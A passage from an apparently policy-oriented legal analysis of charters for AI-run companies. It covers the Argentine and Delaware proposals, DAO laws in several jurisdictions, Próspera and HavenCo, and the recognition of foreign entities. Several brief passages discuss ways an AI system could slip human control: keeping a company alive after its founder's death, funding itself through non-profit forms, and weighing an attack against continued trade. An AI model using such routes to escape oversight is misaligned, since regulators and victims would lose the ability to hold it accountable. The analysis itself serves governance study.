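But the argument also applies to the safeguards that make Delaware's plan attractive, because capital requirements and activity logs cost money. If modest costs are enough to drive businesses offshore, these will too, and Delaware would have to relax its terms whenever a rival offered easier ones. If businesses will bear these costs for the sake of Delaware's courts and reputation, many would probably also pay for a human manager, and the risk that they leave is smaller than assumed. Argentina faces the same problem, because its August concession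 brought back part of what Milei had offered to remove.

Founders could also avoid the AIC without going abroad. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not propose to stop ordinary Delaware LLCs from handing control to AI, so a founder who disliked the sandbox could register an LLC in the same state and avoid the committee. To bring the activity into the open, Delaware would need to restrict AI control of LLCs as well as offer the AIC. The trial's records would cover only companies that agreed to be monitored, so Delaware could not use them to count the founders who had chosen an LLC instead.

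Milei's point about concealment is stronger. A court can do more with a registered company, even a poor one, than with unidentified software, because the company has an address for legal papers and assets in its own name. That benefit depends on people choosing to register. An honest business gains limited liability and easier access to banks, which may be enough to persuade it. A business that makes its money from extortion or stolen data, the kind governments most want to find, gains much less.

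### Who pays when the company cannot

The Argentine and Delaware schemes differ most when a company causes more damage than it can pay for. Suppose the irrigation company's AI agents open the wrong valves and flood a neighbour's vineyard, causing $5 million of damage. The company has only $200,000, so the neighbour is left $4.8 million short.

Under the Argentine government's draft, the neighbour would probably bear most of that loss. Article 30 lets the members set the company's capital at any amount, and article 18 limits their liability to the contributions they promised. If they still owed $50,000 of those contributions, the liquidator could collect it. The neighbour might also sue the director if the director had supervised the system badly.

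The neighbour might also be able to use article 3, which lets a court look past the company to its members or controllers if they used it to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights. The neighbour would not have to prove intent to defraud. But under the draft, courts must apply the rule restrictively, and setting up a company with little money is not a listed ground. A DAO's victims would have the same remedy, plus a claim against the representative in the few cases where that person had done something wrong.

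In Delaware the result would depend on what "adequately capitalised" means. If the committee had required $1 million and the member had let the company's funds fall to $200,000, the member would apparently lose its protection and could owe the remaining $4.8 million. If the member had kept the full $1 million in place, the company would pay that and the neighbour would bear the other $4 million. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give no figure and no method for setting one. The member may also be a company with little money, and losing its protection would then matter little unless the committee had checked its finances too.

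| Scheme | Who checks the money in advance | Who may owe more than the company has |
|---|---|---|
| Argentine government's draft, automated company | Nobody | Directors at fault; members or controllers who misused the company |
| Argentine government's draft, DAO | Nobody | A representative at fault; members or controllers who misused the DAO |
| SIMOSO bill | An insurer, for larger or riskier companies | The insurer; the responsible human |
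| Delaware's AIC | The admission committee | The member, if it underfunded or misused the company |

The August amendment in Argentina could improve the neighbour's position, but a responsible person on a modest salary could not pay $4.8 million, and a responsible company might be as poor as the one that caused the flood. Prosecution might make a human more careful without compensating the victim. The SIMOSO bill deals with this more directly through insurance, because an insurer has the money to pay and a reason to charge more for a system it does not trust. Delaware's capital requirement is useful for ordinary claims but would be an expensive way to prepare for rare disasters, since each company would have to hold enough idle money to cover its own worst case. Insurance spreads that cost over many companies, although it would work less well if they all ran on the same AI model and failed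 together.

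## What crypto-friendly states and offshore centres offer now

The Argentine and Delaware schemes are still proposals, but several other places already charter organisations that run partly on code. Legislators wrote the laws behind these charters for DAOs whose members vote with digital tokens on how to use pooled money. Smart contracts, programs that move assets when set conditions are met, then carry out the result. A founder who wants an AI system to run a business could apply for the same charter.

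Wyoming acted first, in 2021. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* treats a DAO as a special kind of LLC. The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* repeated much of Wyoming's wording. Ras Al Khaimah, one of the seven United Arab Emirates, followed with the *DAO Association Regulations* (2024), which apply only in RAK DAO, a free zone for digital-asset firms. In the zone's name, DAO stands for "Digital Assets Oasis". The newest law is the Bahamas' *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026*, which received assent on March 23, 2026. The Wyoming, Marshall Islands and Bahamian texts do not mention AI.

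| | Wyoming | Marshall Islands | Bahamas | Ras Al Khaimah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May software manage it? | Yes, as far as the articles provide | Yes | Code carries out what token holders decide | A human council manages it |
| Must it have a director? | No | No, but a human must be in control | A "responsible person"; if that is a company, it must name a human | At least two humans |
| Must it identify an owner? | Not under the DAO law | Yes, by passport number | Token holders' wallet addresses | Founders, and anyone who holds 25% of votes for 30 days |
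| Does it need a local agent? | Yes | Yes, one named firm | The responsible person must be local | Yes, or a manager who lives in the UAE |
| Is liability limited? | Yes | Yes | It is legally separate from token holders, with no express cap | Yes, apart from the founders' guarantees |
| Who can dissolve it? | Members, if they manage it; the secretary of state | Members; the registrar; a court | Token holders; the Securities Commission | Token holders; the registrar; a court |

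None of the four texts states what registration costs. The Bahamas lets a minister set the fee, and Ras Al Khaimah lets the registrar set it and accept payment in cryptocurrency.

Wyoming's onshore law sets the fewest conditions of the four, although people usually expect offshore charters to set fewer. A founder who moved from Wyoming to any of the other three jurisdictions would have to involve more people.

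### Wyoming's code-managed company

Wyoming's law originally let a founder choose between management by the members and "algorithmic" management, in which a smart contract ran the company. This did not quite permit an AI manager, because a smart contract follows fixed rules on a blockchain, while a large AI model runs on ordinary servers and may give different answers to the same question.

A founder could write a smart contract that carries out any instruction signed with a particular digital key, and give the key to an AI system. The smart contract would formally be the company's manager, while the AI system made the decisions. Wyoming defines a smart contract as code that carries out an agreement when "specified conditions" occur, and a signed instruction could be such a condition. A judge might object that a program that carries out any signed instruction is not carrying out an agreement,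 but the definition does not clearly exclude it.

The 2021 text gave human members little power over such a company. Members could dissolve a DAO by majority vote only if it was member-managed, and on most points the smart contract overrode the articles if the two conflicted. The state required the contracts to be upgradable but did not require that a human hold the power to upgrade them. A DAO also dissolved if it took no action for a year, but an AI system could easily avoid this by continuing to trade.

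In 2022 Wyoming legislators ended the choice between member-managed and algorithmically managed DAOs. Members and algorithms may now manage a DAO to varying degrees, according to the summary in the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*. The amended statute requires the articles to establish how the DAO "shall be managed by the members", including how much of that management is algorithmic (Justia, *2022 Wyoming Statutes*, 2022). This makes it harder to argue that code can replace the members entirely, although the clause sets no upper limit on the algorithm's share.

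LexDAO (2022), a group of blockchain lawyers, objected that founders would have to describe the algorithm in plain English, perhaps with help from a lawyer who could read smart contracts, whereas before they had only needed to tick a box. The description would be even harder to write for an AI-run company, because nobody can list in advance everything a large model might decide.

A Wyoming DAO must still have at least one member and a registered agent in the state (Counsel Stack, *Wyoming § 17-31-105 (Formation)*, 2026), but the DAO law does not require the member to be human. The 2021 text did not directly settle whether an entity could hold a membership interest in an algorithmically managed DAO, a question raised in a drafting note (Wyoming Legislature, 2021). If an entity can, Bayern's two companies that own each other could both be Wyoming DAOs, subject to the same doubts about whether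 a court would tolerate the arrangement.

Wyoming has since added a second form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least 100 members. Alabama has passed a version with the same minimum, which lets an association conduct all its governance on a blockchain, according to Beta Briefing's *The Frontier Desk* (2026). These laws suit large online communities. A founder who wanted an AI system in charge would have to recruit 100 people willing to let it run the association, or register many shell companies if the law counted companies as members. *The Frontier Desk* also relays a warning that an Alabama association may still need a licence to transmit money, so legal status alone might not let it handle payments.

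### Registering in the Marshall Islands

Take a founder who wants an AI system to run a business that sells crossword puzzles. In the Marshall Islands, registration would go as follows:

1. The founder signs a certificate of formation and an LLC agreement. These state that the company is a DAO, choose algorithmic management and give a public identifier for the smart contract that will run it.
2. The founder names at least one member, who may be someone else.
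3. The company takes MIDAO Directory Services, a private firm, as its registered agent and uses the firm's address as its own. The act names MIDAO, so the founder cannot choose another agent.
4. The company reports its beneficial owners to the registrar, giving each one's name, date of birth, address, digital wallets and the number of an unexpired passport.
5. If the application complies with the act, the registrar must approve it within 30 days.
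6. The company repeats the ownership report every year.

Step 4 requires a human, because an AI system has no passport. The founder could not avoid this by dividing the membership among many members. If no member holds 25 per cent, then under the act the requirement applies to whoever has "actual, effective, or sufficient responsibility or control".

A human also has to stay in control after registration. The registrar can order the dissolution of a DAO that is no longer under the control of "at least one (1) natural person". This excludes Bayern's paired companies, which would each have a member but no human in control. A DAO also dissolves if all its members resign, which excludes his company without members.

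The act does not define control. Since it allows a smart contract to handle daily management, the most sensible reading of control is the power to replace that contract or close the company, even if no one uses that power. On that reading, the puzzle business is safe from dissolution while the founder can still switch off the AI system, but it could be dissolved if the founder has handed over the only key and remains a member in name only.

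The registrar would have trouble telling these two situations apart, because the annual report covers the owners and their wallets but not who can change the code. If the founder died, the AI system could keep filing the same details, at least until the founder's passport expired. The original 2022 act punished false ownership reports with fines of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (Amendment) Act, 2023* (2023) left penalties to regulations, which the government issued in 2024.

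MIDAO, a local business, gains a customer with every registration, so it would profit from registering AI-run companies too. It already has close ties to government. According to Island Times, its president and co-founder, Bobby Muller, is a former chief secretary of the Marshall Islands, and he promoted DAOs as a less hierarchical way for people to organise.

Registration would not get the puzzle business a bank account. The law firm NeoLegal, which sells these structures, says that most Marshall Islands companies pair with a second company in DMCC, a free zone in Dubai, and bank through that. The founder would also have to satisfy Dubai's company rules and a Dubai bank's checks. An AI system that had obtained a charter with one person's passport might therefore need help from several more people to use it.

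### Registering in Ras Al Khaimah

The same business would need a larger group of people in Ras Al Khaimah:

1. Between two and ten founding members sign the application. They may be companies, but a company must identify its beneficial owners.
2. Each founder gives a guarantee, which is a promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the association goes into liquidation and cannot pay its debts. The registrar may set a minimum and require some of the money in advance.
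3. The founders name a council of at least two adults. Companies cannot serve, and the registrar must approve each member.
4. The council appoints a manager who lives in the UAE, or a licensed firm as registered agent.
5. The founders submit a constitution, a business plan and details of the smart contracts. The code must be open source, and the association must run on a blockchain that anyone can join.
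6. The registrar screens the application and can refuse it without giving reasons, and the founders cannot appeal. If it succeeds, the association receives a certificate, a registration number and a licence for its particular trade.

The required human here is a full manager, since the council administers the assets, negotiates contracts and must use the care of a reasonably prudent person. The council could adopt each of the AI system's proposals, but when only two members vote they have to agree, so either could block a proposal. At least two members also have to sign the yearly accounts, which an auditor then examines.

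The association cannot pay dividends and must spend its income on its stated purpose. These restrictions would deter most human investors but would matter much less for an AI system that spent its earnings on servers. Non-profit rules are therefore a poor safeguard against the self-funding systems that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

Striking the association off the register would be a more serious threat to such a system. The registrar can do so if, for example, the association commits a crime or doesn't pay its annual fee. After three years off the register, the association dissolves and its remaining property goes to the emirate's government, although a court can later restore the association.

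### The Bahamas' responsible person

The Bahamian law adds DAO status to an existing legal form. The applicant must first be a limited partnership, a purpose trust or a certain type of licensed investment fund. It then applies to the Securities Commission, which must be satisfied that the DAO is secure and sufficiently decentralised.

In the Bahamas, every DAO must have a responsible person, either an adult resident or a Bahamian company that names a human to act for it. This person is accountable for what the DAO does and may reject a vote that would lead to an unlawful contract or one outside the DAO's purpose. A responsible person who refuses to follow any other vote, even because the proposal is reckless, risks removal and personal liability. If an AI system wrote the proposals and the token holders approved them by habit, the responsible person could do little about bad but legal decisions.

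While the post is vacant, the token holders may vote only on a replacement, and after ten business days the commission can appoint one.

The rules on voting are a bigger obstacle to AI control. A DAO must prevent any person or connected group from holding a "significant percentage" of the voting tokens, so an AI system could not lawfully secure its position by placing most of them with companies it ran. It would have to keep the support of many independent holders, who could vote to replace it. The DAO must also commit not to register in another country, though its founders could still set up a separate copy elsewhere.

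### Foundations in Abu Dhabi and the Cayman Islands

Foundations are another option for an ownerless AI business. In 2023, Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone with its own commercial law, created a type of foundation for blockchain projects. According to Afridi & Angell's *The ADGM DLT Regulations* (2024), such a foundation has separate legal personality, and holding tokens does not by itself make someone liable for its acts.

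The foundation has no owners, but Afridi & Angell report that a council of two to 16 members runs it, with veto rights that the founders cannot reduce in the charter. A guardian, whom the founder or the council appoints, checks that the foundation keeps to its objectives. An AI system could advise the council, but the foundation's founder could not remove the council's veto through drafting, the way the founder Bayern describes might remove the members of an American LLC.

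Registration also does not permit a foundation to do financial business. ADGM explained in its 2023 consultation that the office registering these foundations cannot decide whether a token needs a financial licence, so an AI-run foundation that issued tokens might have to persuade a second regulator.

The Cayman Islands' foundation company, introduced in 2017, can continue without members if it has a supervisor. Directors run it, and a locally licensed firm must act as its secretary. It is the closest of these forms to a company that nobody owns, but people still hold its offices. Malta's 2018 law on innovative technology arrangements instead lets an authority certify software. The certificate does not create a legal person, so a certified AI system would still need a company to hold assets.

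### What the free zones say about AI agents

ADGM has discussed AI agents specifically. On April 28, 2026, it announced a report by its Registration Authority and the think tank Hashed Open Research on a private meeting of about 40 senior figures from finance and government. Participants thought that dealings between machines could outgrow systems built for people, and that personal AI agents might become a common way to take part in the digital economy. The authority's chief executive, Rashed Al Blooshi, said the most important controls include identity, permissions, auditability and clarity about rights.

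These controls would help officials supervise agents that work for somebody. The announcement does not offer the agents legal status or suggest that an agent could run a foundation, the way Delaware's plan would let one run a company.

Ras Al Khaimah has gone further in its marketing. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the emirate renamed its digital-assets zone Innovation City as part of a plan to become the first "AI-powered free zone", which would use AI to speed up company formation. The zone has also put business identities on a blockchain, which Middle East AI News' *RAK's Innovation City puts business identity on blockchain* presents as infrastructure for autonomous agents. But the system identifies the organisation behind a transaction, and the agent remains that organisation's tool. A zone can advertise itself to AI businesses this way without changing its rule that council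 members must be human.

### Why the laws still require people

The original customers had no reason to object to human officers, since a group with thousands of human members can easily find two for a council. These customers wanted a legal entity to avoid the kind of personal liability at issue in *Sarcuni*. When Ras Al Khaimah launched its regime, the zone's chief executive told Unlock Blockchain that people from the industry had designed it around the industry's needs.

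Other requirements reflect local preferences. All four laws require a local agent or officer who can receive legal papers. The Bahamian limits on concentrated voting protect token holders from a dominant insider, as expected of a law that a securities regulator administers.

Outside pressure probably explains more of the rules on identity. The best evidence is how the Marshall Islands changed Wyoming's text. Its legislators kept algorithmic management and copied Wyoming's warning to members almost word for word. But they added the passport report and the rule on human control, and they made the certificate override the smart contract, the reverse of Wyoming's rule. They also dropped two of Wyoming's safeguards, the requirement that code be upgradeable and the dissolution of inactive DAOs. If they had simply been more cautious than Wyoming, they would have had little reason to drop these.

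The additions help officials find a person behind the company, which is the aim of international rules against money laundering. The rule on control follows from the ownership report, since a company that no human controls could not truthfully complete one. A small offshore state that ignores such rules risks losing access to foreign banks. Wyoming faces no comparable threat, and its DAO law does not require an owner's name.

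The Marshall Islands Judiciary's *Selected Regulations* lists the regulations for DAOs alongside others, including rules on money laundering and on exchanging account information with other countries. NeoLegal expects disclosure there to keep moving towards the standards of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Abu Dhabi has moved in the same direction. When it created its blockchain foundations, it brought them under its ownership rules through ADGM's *Beneficial Ownership and Control Regulations (Amendment No. 1) 2023*. It tightened scrutiny of owners and foundations again in May 2026. *ADGM’s 2026 Commercial Law Reform Signals a Clear Shift* (Michael, 2026) links that change to a worldwide push for transparency and stronger controls on money laundering.

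Local preferences would be easier to remove than the other kind of requirement. A host that wanted AI-run companies could delete its rule on human control with a one-line amendment whenever it had the votes, and the Marshall Islands amended its DAO act within a year of passing it. But the puzzle business would still need a passport number for its ownership report. Even if the government dropped that requirement too, the Dubai bank could refuse to open an account until it knew who was in charge.

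## Próspera and other special zones as possible hosts

The Marshall Islands can drop its rule on human control only by changing national law. A special economic zone, an area of a country with its own business law, may be able to change its rules without going back to the national legislature. A few of these zones, often called charter cities, aim for a nearly complete legal system of their own, with a civil code, a company register and arbitrators. The council of such a zone could vote to admit AI-run companies.

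Of the special zones that might host AI-owned assets, Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has gone furthest. But the Honduran Supreme Court has since ruled that the law authorizing the zone was never valid, which puts the legal status of every company registered there in doubt.

### How Próspera makes its law

In 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow autonomous regions, an idea promoted by the American economist Paul Romer. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history hostile to the project, says the Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012. Two months later Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed it. In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution again to create employment and economic development zones, or ZEDEs, and passed a statute setting out their powers later that year.

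Próspera opened in 2020. Its promoter is Honduras Próspera, a company led by the financier Erick Brimen and backed by venture funds linked to Peter Thiel and Sam Altman.

Tercera Información describes the zones' autonomy as absolute, while Honduras Próspera calls them "semi-autonomous" and says they remained subject to the constitution. The company's description is closer to the legal text, because Honduran criminal law still applied and a national committee had to approve each zone's rules. But the president's office appointed that committee, so the committee was a weak check on the zones while the president supported them.

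A nine-member council makes Próspera's own rules. The promoter appoints four members and decisions need a two-thirds majority, so those four can together block any decision. The zone has its own company register, and its civil code draws heavily on American common law. A firm in a regulated industry, such as medicine or finance, can adopt the rules of a country on an approved list, propose its own rules, or operate without industry rules and be liable for any harm under the zone's common law. Regulated firms must carry liability insurance, and disputes go by default to a private arbitration centre.

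### How an AI-run company would apply

Suppose a founder wants an AI system to read X-rays for clinics abroad, with no doctor involved. The founder, or someone else with a verifiable identity, would first have to sign the zone's residency contract, because an AI system can't be a party to one. The founder would then register a company and, since the zone's code borrows from American law, might try Bayern's LLC without members or his paired LLCs. The result would be even harder to predict than in Delaware, because the zone has so few decided cases.

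The choice of regulation would help with a different problem, which is what the software is allowed to do. The company could propose a rule allowing software to read X-rays without a licensed radiologist, and the zone could approve it. But the rule would have no effect in the clinics' own countries, where the law might still require a radiologist to sign the report.

Insurance would probably be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the system misses a serious illness once in 100,000 scans and each miss costs $500,000, for an expected cost of $5 a scan. If the insurer fears that the true rate is one in 10,000, it will want at least $50. It might offer the lower price on condition that a radiologist checks doubtful scans and can switch the system off. The policy would then bring back the requirement for a human, even though the zone's company law had none.

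An injured patient would be better protected here than under the Argentine government's draft, which lets a company start with almost no money and no insurance. The arbitration rule is less helpful because it binds people who signed a contract, and the patient didn't sign one. The patient could sue at home, but would need a court with power over the company or its insurer.

Próspera is best known for its biotechnology ventures, but it has also promoted robotics, including a workshop where robotic arms cut timber for buildings. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, writes that the zone plans to promote investments on the mainland, including data centres. None of these projects requires an AI system to have economic rights.

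### Repeal, and a ruling that reached back to the start

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE statute and voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but it never held the second vote that a constitutional change requires. So for more than two years, the constitution still provided for the zones, but no statute governed them.

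Honduras's Supreme Court struck down the legal framework for the zones, known as ZEDEs, in September 2024. *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026) explains that a majority of the judges held that both the 2013 amendment and the statute were unconstitutional because they conflicted with articles that Congress has no power to change, including those on territory, the courts and economic planning. The ruling applies *ex tunc* (from the beginning), so in law the zones should never have existed.

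This is much worse for a company than an ordinary repeal. A repeal normally leaves past acts alone, so a company registered in 2021 would have existed at least until 2022. If the register was void, a clinic that owed the X-ray company $80,000 could argue that the company had never legally existed and so was owed nothing. Courts often protect people who relied in good faith on a law that was later struck down, but the company would have to persuade a court to protect it before it could collect.

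Nasry Asfura's government, which took office in January 2026, has sent mixed signals about Próspera. Pineda reports that on July 17 the economy minister and Jorge Colindres, Próspera's chief official, signed an agreement recognising the zone as an intermediary with foreign investors. Two months later the state's lawyers accused Colindres of treason.

The dispute began when Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor". The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, filed a criminal complaint against Colindres and the new appointee for treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). Aspra argued that no act or appointment made under the zone's authority was valid after the court's ruling. Próspera responded by proposing talks with his office and other institutions (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas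 tras denuncia de la PGR*). That month, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still described the zones as legally void.

Próspera has kept operating and, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), has strengthened its hold on its land in Roatán. A zone can evidently outlast its legal basis for some time if nobody closes it by force. This is much more useful to a laboratory with a building on the island than to an AI-run company whose only tie to the zone is an entry in its register.

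### The treaty claim

In December 2022 Honduras Próspera and two related companies filed a claim against Honduras at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. They rely on a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR), and on a contract in which Honduras promised them legal stability. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) dates the contract to March 2021 and its amendment to November 18, ten days before the election that the zones' supporters lost.

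The company's general counsel put the claim at $10.775 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual economic output, and said the country could avoid paying by honouring a 50-year guarantee, according to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*. *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (Mealey's, 2026) says the companies now seek $1.6 billion for the loss of land-use rights, but a week later IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gave $10.8 billion. The companies may have reduced the claim, or the smaller sum may be one part of it.

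Honduras has lost both attempts to narrow or end the case early. It first argued that the companies should have gone to Honduran courts before seeking arbitration, and the tribunal rejected this in February 2025. It then asked the tribunal to rule on several objections before hearing the rest of the case, including that Próspera had not been set up properly even under the ZEDE law. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) refused this request in March, mainly because the objections overlapped with the main dispute or would not resolve it. The tribunal has not yet decided whether Honduras owes anything. Its members planned to inspect the investments in Roatán and La Ceiba in October.

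Honduras left ICSID in 2024 under Castro, but the case continued. Honduras signed the convention again under Asfura on March 6, 2026, and *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026) gives August 16 as the date membership took effect. IISD notes that Indigenous and human-rights groups opposed the return, warning that the system puts transnational capital ahead of collective rights and territorial sovereignty.

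Even if the investors won completely, other companies on Próspera's register would gain little. Under the trade agreement, a tribunal can award money or the return of property, but it can't order Honduras to restore a legal system. Only investors from other member countries can bring claims, and the three claimants qualify because Delaware and Texas chartered them. An AI company created by the zone and owned by nobody has no foreign investor, so it would probably have no claim under the treaty.

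Próspera warns its users that anyone who relies on the zone's legal stability accepts "all risks of loss" from the repeal and the court ruling, although they may still bring claims against the Honduran government.

### What a zone borrows from the state around it

A zone can run a register, but it can't sign treaties or supervise a national banking system. Under the law of recognition, a foreign court deciding whether a zone company exists will usually look at the law of the surrounding state. A bank asked to open an account for the X-ray company would make a similar check, and in Honduras it would find that the attorney general regards the zone's acts as void.

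Outside firms still deal with Próspera. In July 2026 it agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to the Honduran newspaper La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). The partner named in that agreement is Honduras Próspera, a Delaware corporation, so the deal is little evidence of whether a large company would trust a charter issued by the zone.

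Doubts about continuity also weaken Salib and Goldstein's safety argument, which relies on an AI system expecting to keep trading. If each year's trade is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, future trade is worth 20. If the system also sees a 10 per cent chance each year that its host will cancel its charter, the discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and future trade is worth only 1/(1 − 0.855), or about 6.9. An attack worth 10 would therefore be worth less than continued trade under a secure charter, but more under this one.

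### HavenCo and the limits of having no state

A founder might instead try to avoid a host state altogether, as HavenCo did in 2000. It rented out servers on Sealand, a wartime gun platform about seven miles off the English coast, where a former army officer named Roy Bates had proclaimed a principality in 1967. The service was meant to let customers store data beyond the reach of other countries' courts. But no state recognised Sealand, and it had been inside Britain's territorial waters since Britain extended them in 1987.

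HavenCo failed even though the British government never raided its platform. Its co-founder Ryan Lackey left in 2002 and later said it had attracted only about ten customers, mostly online casinos. Its internet connection was slow, the platform was expensive to supply, and ordinary data centres were cheaper for anyone who did not need protection from a government. HavenCo also banned spam and hacking from its servers, partly because the networks that connected it to the internet could have cut it off.

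James Grimmelmann, a law professor who published a history of HavenCo in 2012, argues that the company had escaped other countries' law without gaining any dependable law of its own. When Lackey wanted to host a video service that would have broken foreign copyright law, the Bates family refused. The family later took over the business, and Lackey had no independent court where he could challenge the takeover. HavenCo's website went dark in 2008.

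Some of this was due to bad management and bad timing, since HavenCo opened just as the dot-com boom ended. An AI-run company today could also rent servers in several countries instead of using a platform in the sea. But the problem with the host would remain, because an ownerless company depends on its charter more than HavenCo did, and if the host changed the terms, the company could challenge the change only in the host's own courts.

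HavenCo's customers also remained subject to their home governments, which could prosecute a casino's owners or stop banks from paying the casino even if they could not reach its servers. An ownerless AI company has no owners to prosecute, but it still needs payments from people who live under ordinary law.

### Other zones

Newer projects have mostly tried to stay closer to their host state.

| Project | Source of its law | What an AI-run company would meet | Who could end it |
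|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | A 2025 statute and an agreement for each zone | Whatever the agreement allows | Parliament or the courts |
| Gelephu, Bhutan | A royal charter and borrowed foreign statutes | Singapore's rules on directors | Bhutan's own institutions |
| American "freedom cities" | Proposed federal law | Federal law and probably a state's company law | Congress or the courts |

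Saint Kitts and Nevis passed its law on "special sustainability zones" in 2025. The best-known project is Destiny, which the bitcoin investor Olivier Janssens wants to build on Nevis. The law is subject to the national constitution, so a court could strike down a zone's powers, as one did in Honduras. A founder may not need the zone, because Nevis has chartered offshore LLCs since 1995 and foreign lawyers know how they work.

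Gelephu Mindfulness City, which Bhutan's king announced in 2023, borrowed much of its law from abroad. In 2024 it adopted a group of Singaporean statutes, including the Companies Act, and financial rules from Abu Dhabi Global Market. This gives foreign firms rules they recognise and many court decisions to consult. But Singapore's act requires directors to be adult humans and at least one of them to live locally. Unless Gelephu changes the borrowed text, the X-ray company would need a human director there, which it would not need as a Wyoming DAO. Each change would also make the law less familiar to foreign firms, and familiarity was the main reason for borrowing it.

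Donald Trump proposed in 2023 to build up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. A coalition with links to Próspera's backers has since lobbied for cities with lighter regulation, which a federal statute or an agreement between states might create. Such a city would have the advantage over Próspera of being inside the American banking system and under American courts. Utah's ban on AI personhood would normally apply on federal land in Utah, but Congress could override it when creating a city there. However, the cities' supporters mostly want faster permits for building and for testing new technology, which don't require a new kind of legal person.

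### Experiment, consent and exit

Romer originally argued for new cities as a way to reduce poverty. He thought that people in badly governed countries could gain a great deal from moving to one with better rules, and that a government could try those rules in one place without imposing them on everyone. Defenders of Próspera add that its residents agree to its rules by contract and can leave if they dislike them.

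The argument from experiment applies fairly well to AI-run companies. A zone could admit 50 of them, require insurance, publish the claims, and close the scheme if the losses were too high. That would produce better evidence than the current debate, which is about companies that hardly exist. But the scheme would need an independent body to collect the results, because a zone funded by fees has a reason to hide bad results. Romer left the Honduran project in 2012 after the government signed a deal with investors without telling the transparency commission he was supposed to lead.

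The founder and the clinics consented to deal with the X-ray company, but the patient and the patient's government did not. Insurance can pay the patient, but it doesn't settle whether the zone should have been able to license the company.

Critics in Honduras mainly object that private investors gained powers that belong to the state. Pineda calls Próspera an enclave state and complains that it plans projects on the Garífuna people's land near La Ceiba without first consulting them. *The Corporate Assault on Honduras* (Institute for Policy Studies, 2024) calls the zone a "flagrant transfer of sovereignty". This criticism gets much of its force from the removal of the judges in 2012 and from the record of Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress at the time and later became president. An American court convicted him of drug trafficking, and Trump pardoned him in 2025.

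The Intercept (2024) argues that investors are using arbitration to impose policies that voters had rejected. The investors can reply that they built on Honduran land under laws and a contract that the government at the time had approved. Both points can be right, and a tribunal may award compensation for a promise that Honduras should never have made. The threat of such claims can also protect a zone from closure. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Massimo Mazzone, who owns a second zone called Morazán, told the government in 2024 to let the zone operate or "face international consequences".

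The right to leave is most valuable to those who can move easily. An AI-controlled company could register elsewhere and copy its software to new servers within days, if another host would accept it, while the villagers of Crawfish Rock, beside Próspera, would have to give up their homes. A zone competing for AI-controlled companies therefore has more reason to listen to them than to its neighbours, unless national law gives the neighbours a say.

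## Whether other countries must recognise the foreign entity

A company's charter takes effect automatically only in the country that issued it. If an AI-run company from a small island sues a customer in Ohio, an Ohio judge must decide whether the company legally exists, using Ohio's conflict-of-laws rules, which determine when to apply foreign law. Each country has its own such rules, and no worldwide treaty obliges one country to recognise another's companies.

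Governments have twice drafted treaties on recognising foreign companies, but neither took effect. In 1956 the Hague Conference, an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on private law, produced a convention covering foreign companies and associations. It needed five ratifications and got three, from Belgium, France and the Netherlands. Even if it had taken effect, it would have let a country refuse to recognise a company that was actually managed from that country's own territory. The members of the European Economic Community signed a similar convention in Brussels in 1968.

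### Which country's law governs a company

Most countries start from one of two rules. Under the incorporation rule, which England, Switzerland and the Netherlands follow, the law of the place where a company is registered governs it. Under the real-seat rule, the law of the place where it is actually managed governs it. A company registered in Bermuda and run from Munich is a Bermudian company under the incorporation rule. Under the real-seat rule, German law governs it, and it isn't a valid German company because it was never registered in Germany.

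The BGH, Germany's highest civil court, defended the real-seat rule in the dispute that led to the European Court of Justice's *Überseering* judgment (2002). It argued that founders who can choose any law will choose the one that suits them, even though the company also affects its creditors, workers and the state where it is managed. A restricting state could defend its rule on human directors with the same argument. The argument for the incorporation rule is certainty, because anyone can check a register, while a place of management is hard to prove and may change unintentionally.

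American courts follow the internal-affairs doctrine, a version of the incorporation rule. The law of the chartering state governs relations between a company, its managers and its owners, including who validly manages it and whether the owners owe its debts. Other states apply their own law to almost everything else. If a Delaware company's delivery robot injured a pedestrian in Columbus, Delaware law would determine whether an AI system could be the company's manager, and Ohio law would normally determine what the company owed the pedestrian.

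Some states have made exceptions. California applies several of its own rules to outside corporations that do most of their business there and have most of their voting shares held there. Delaware's Supreme Court refused to follow that law in 2005. An ownerless company has no voting shares, so it would not meet California's test.

Under either rule, a court can also refuse to apply a foreign law if the result would offend its own country's fundamental values. Judges use this public-policy exception sparingly, and a mere difference between the two countries' laws is not enough to justify it.

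"Recognition" can refer to several questions, which a court may answer under different laws:

| Question | Law that usually decides it |
|---|---|
| Does the company exist? | The place of registration, or the real seat |
| Who may act for it? | The same law |
| May it own this asset? | For land, the place where the land is |
| May it do business here? | The place where it does the business |

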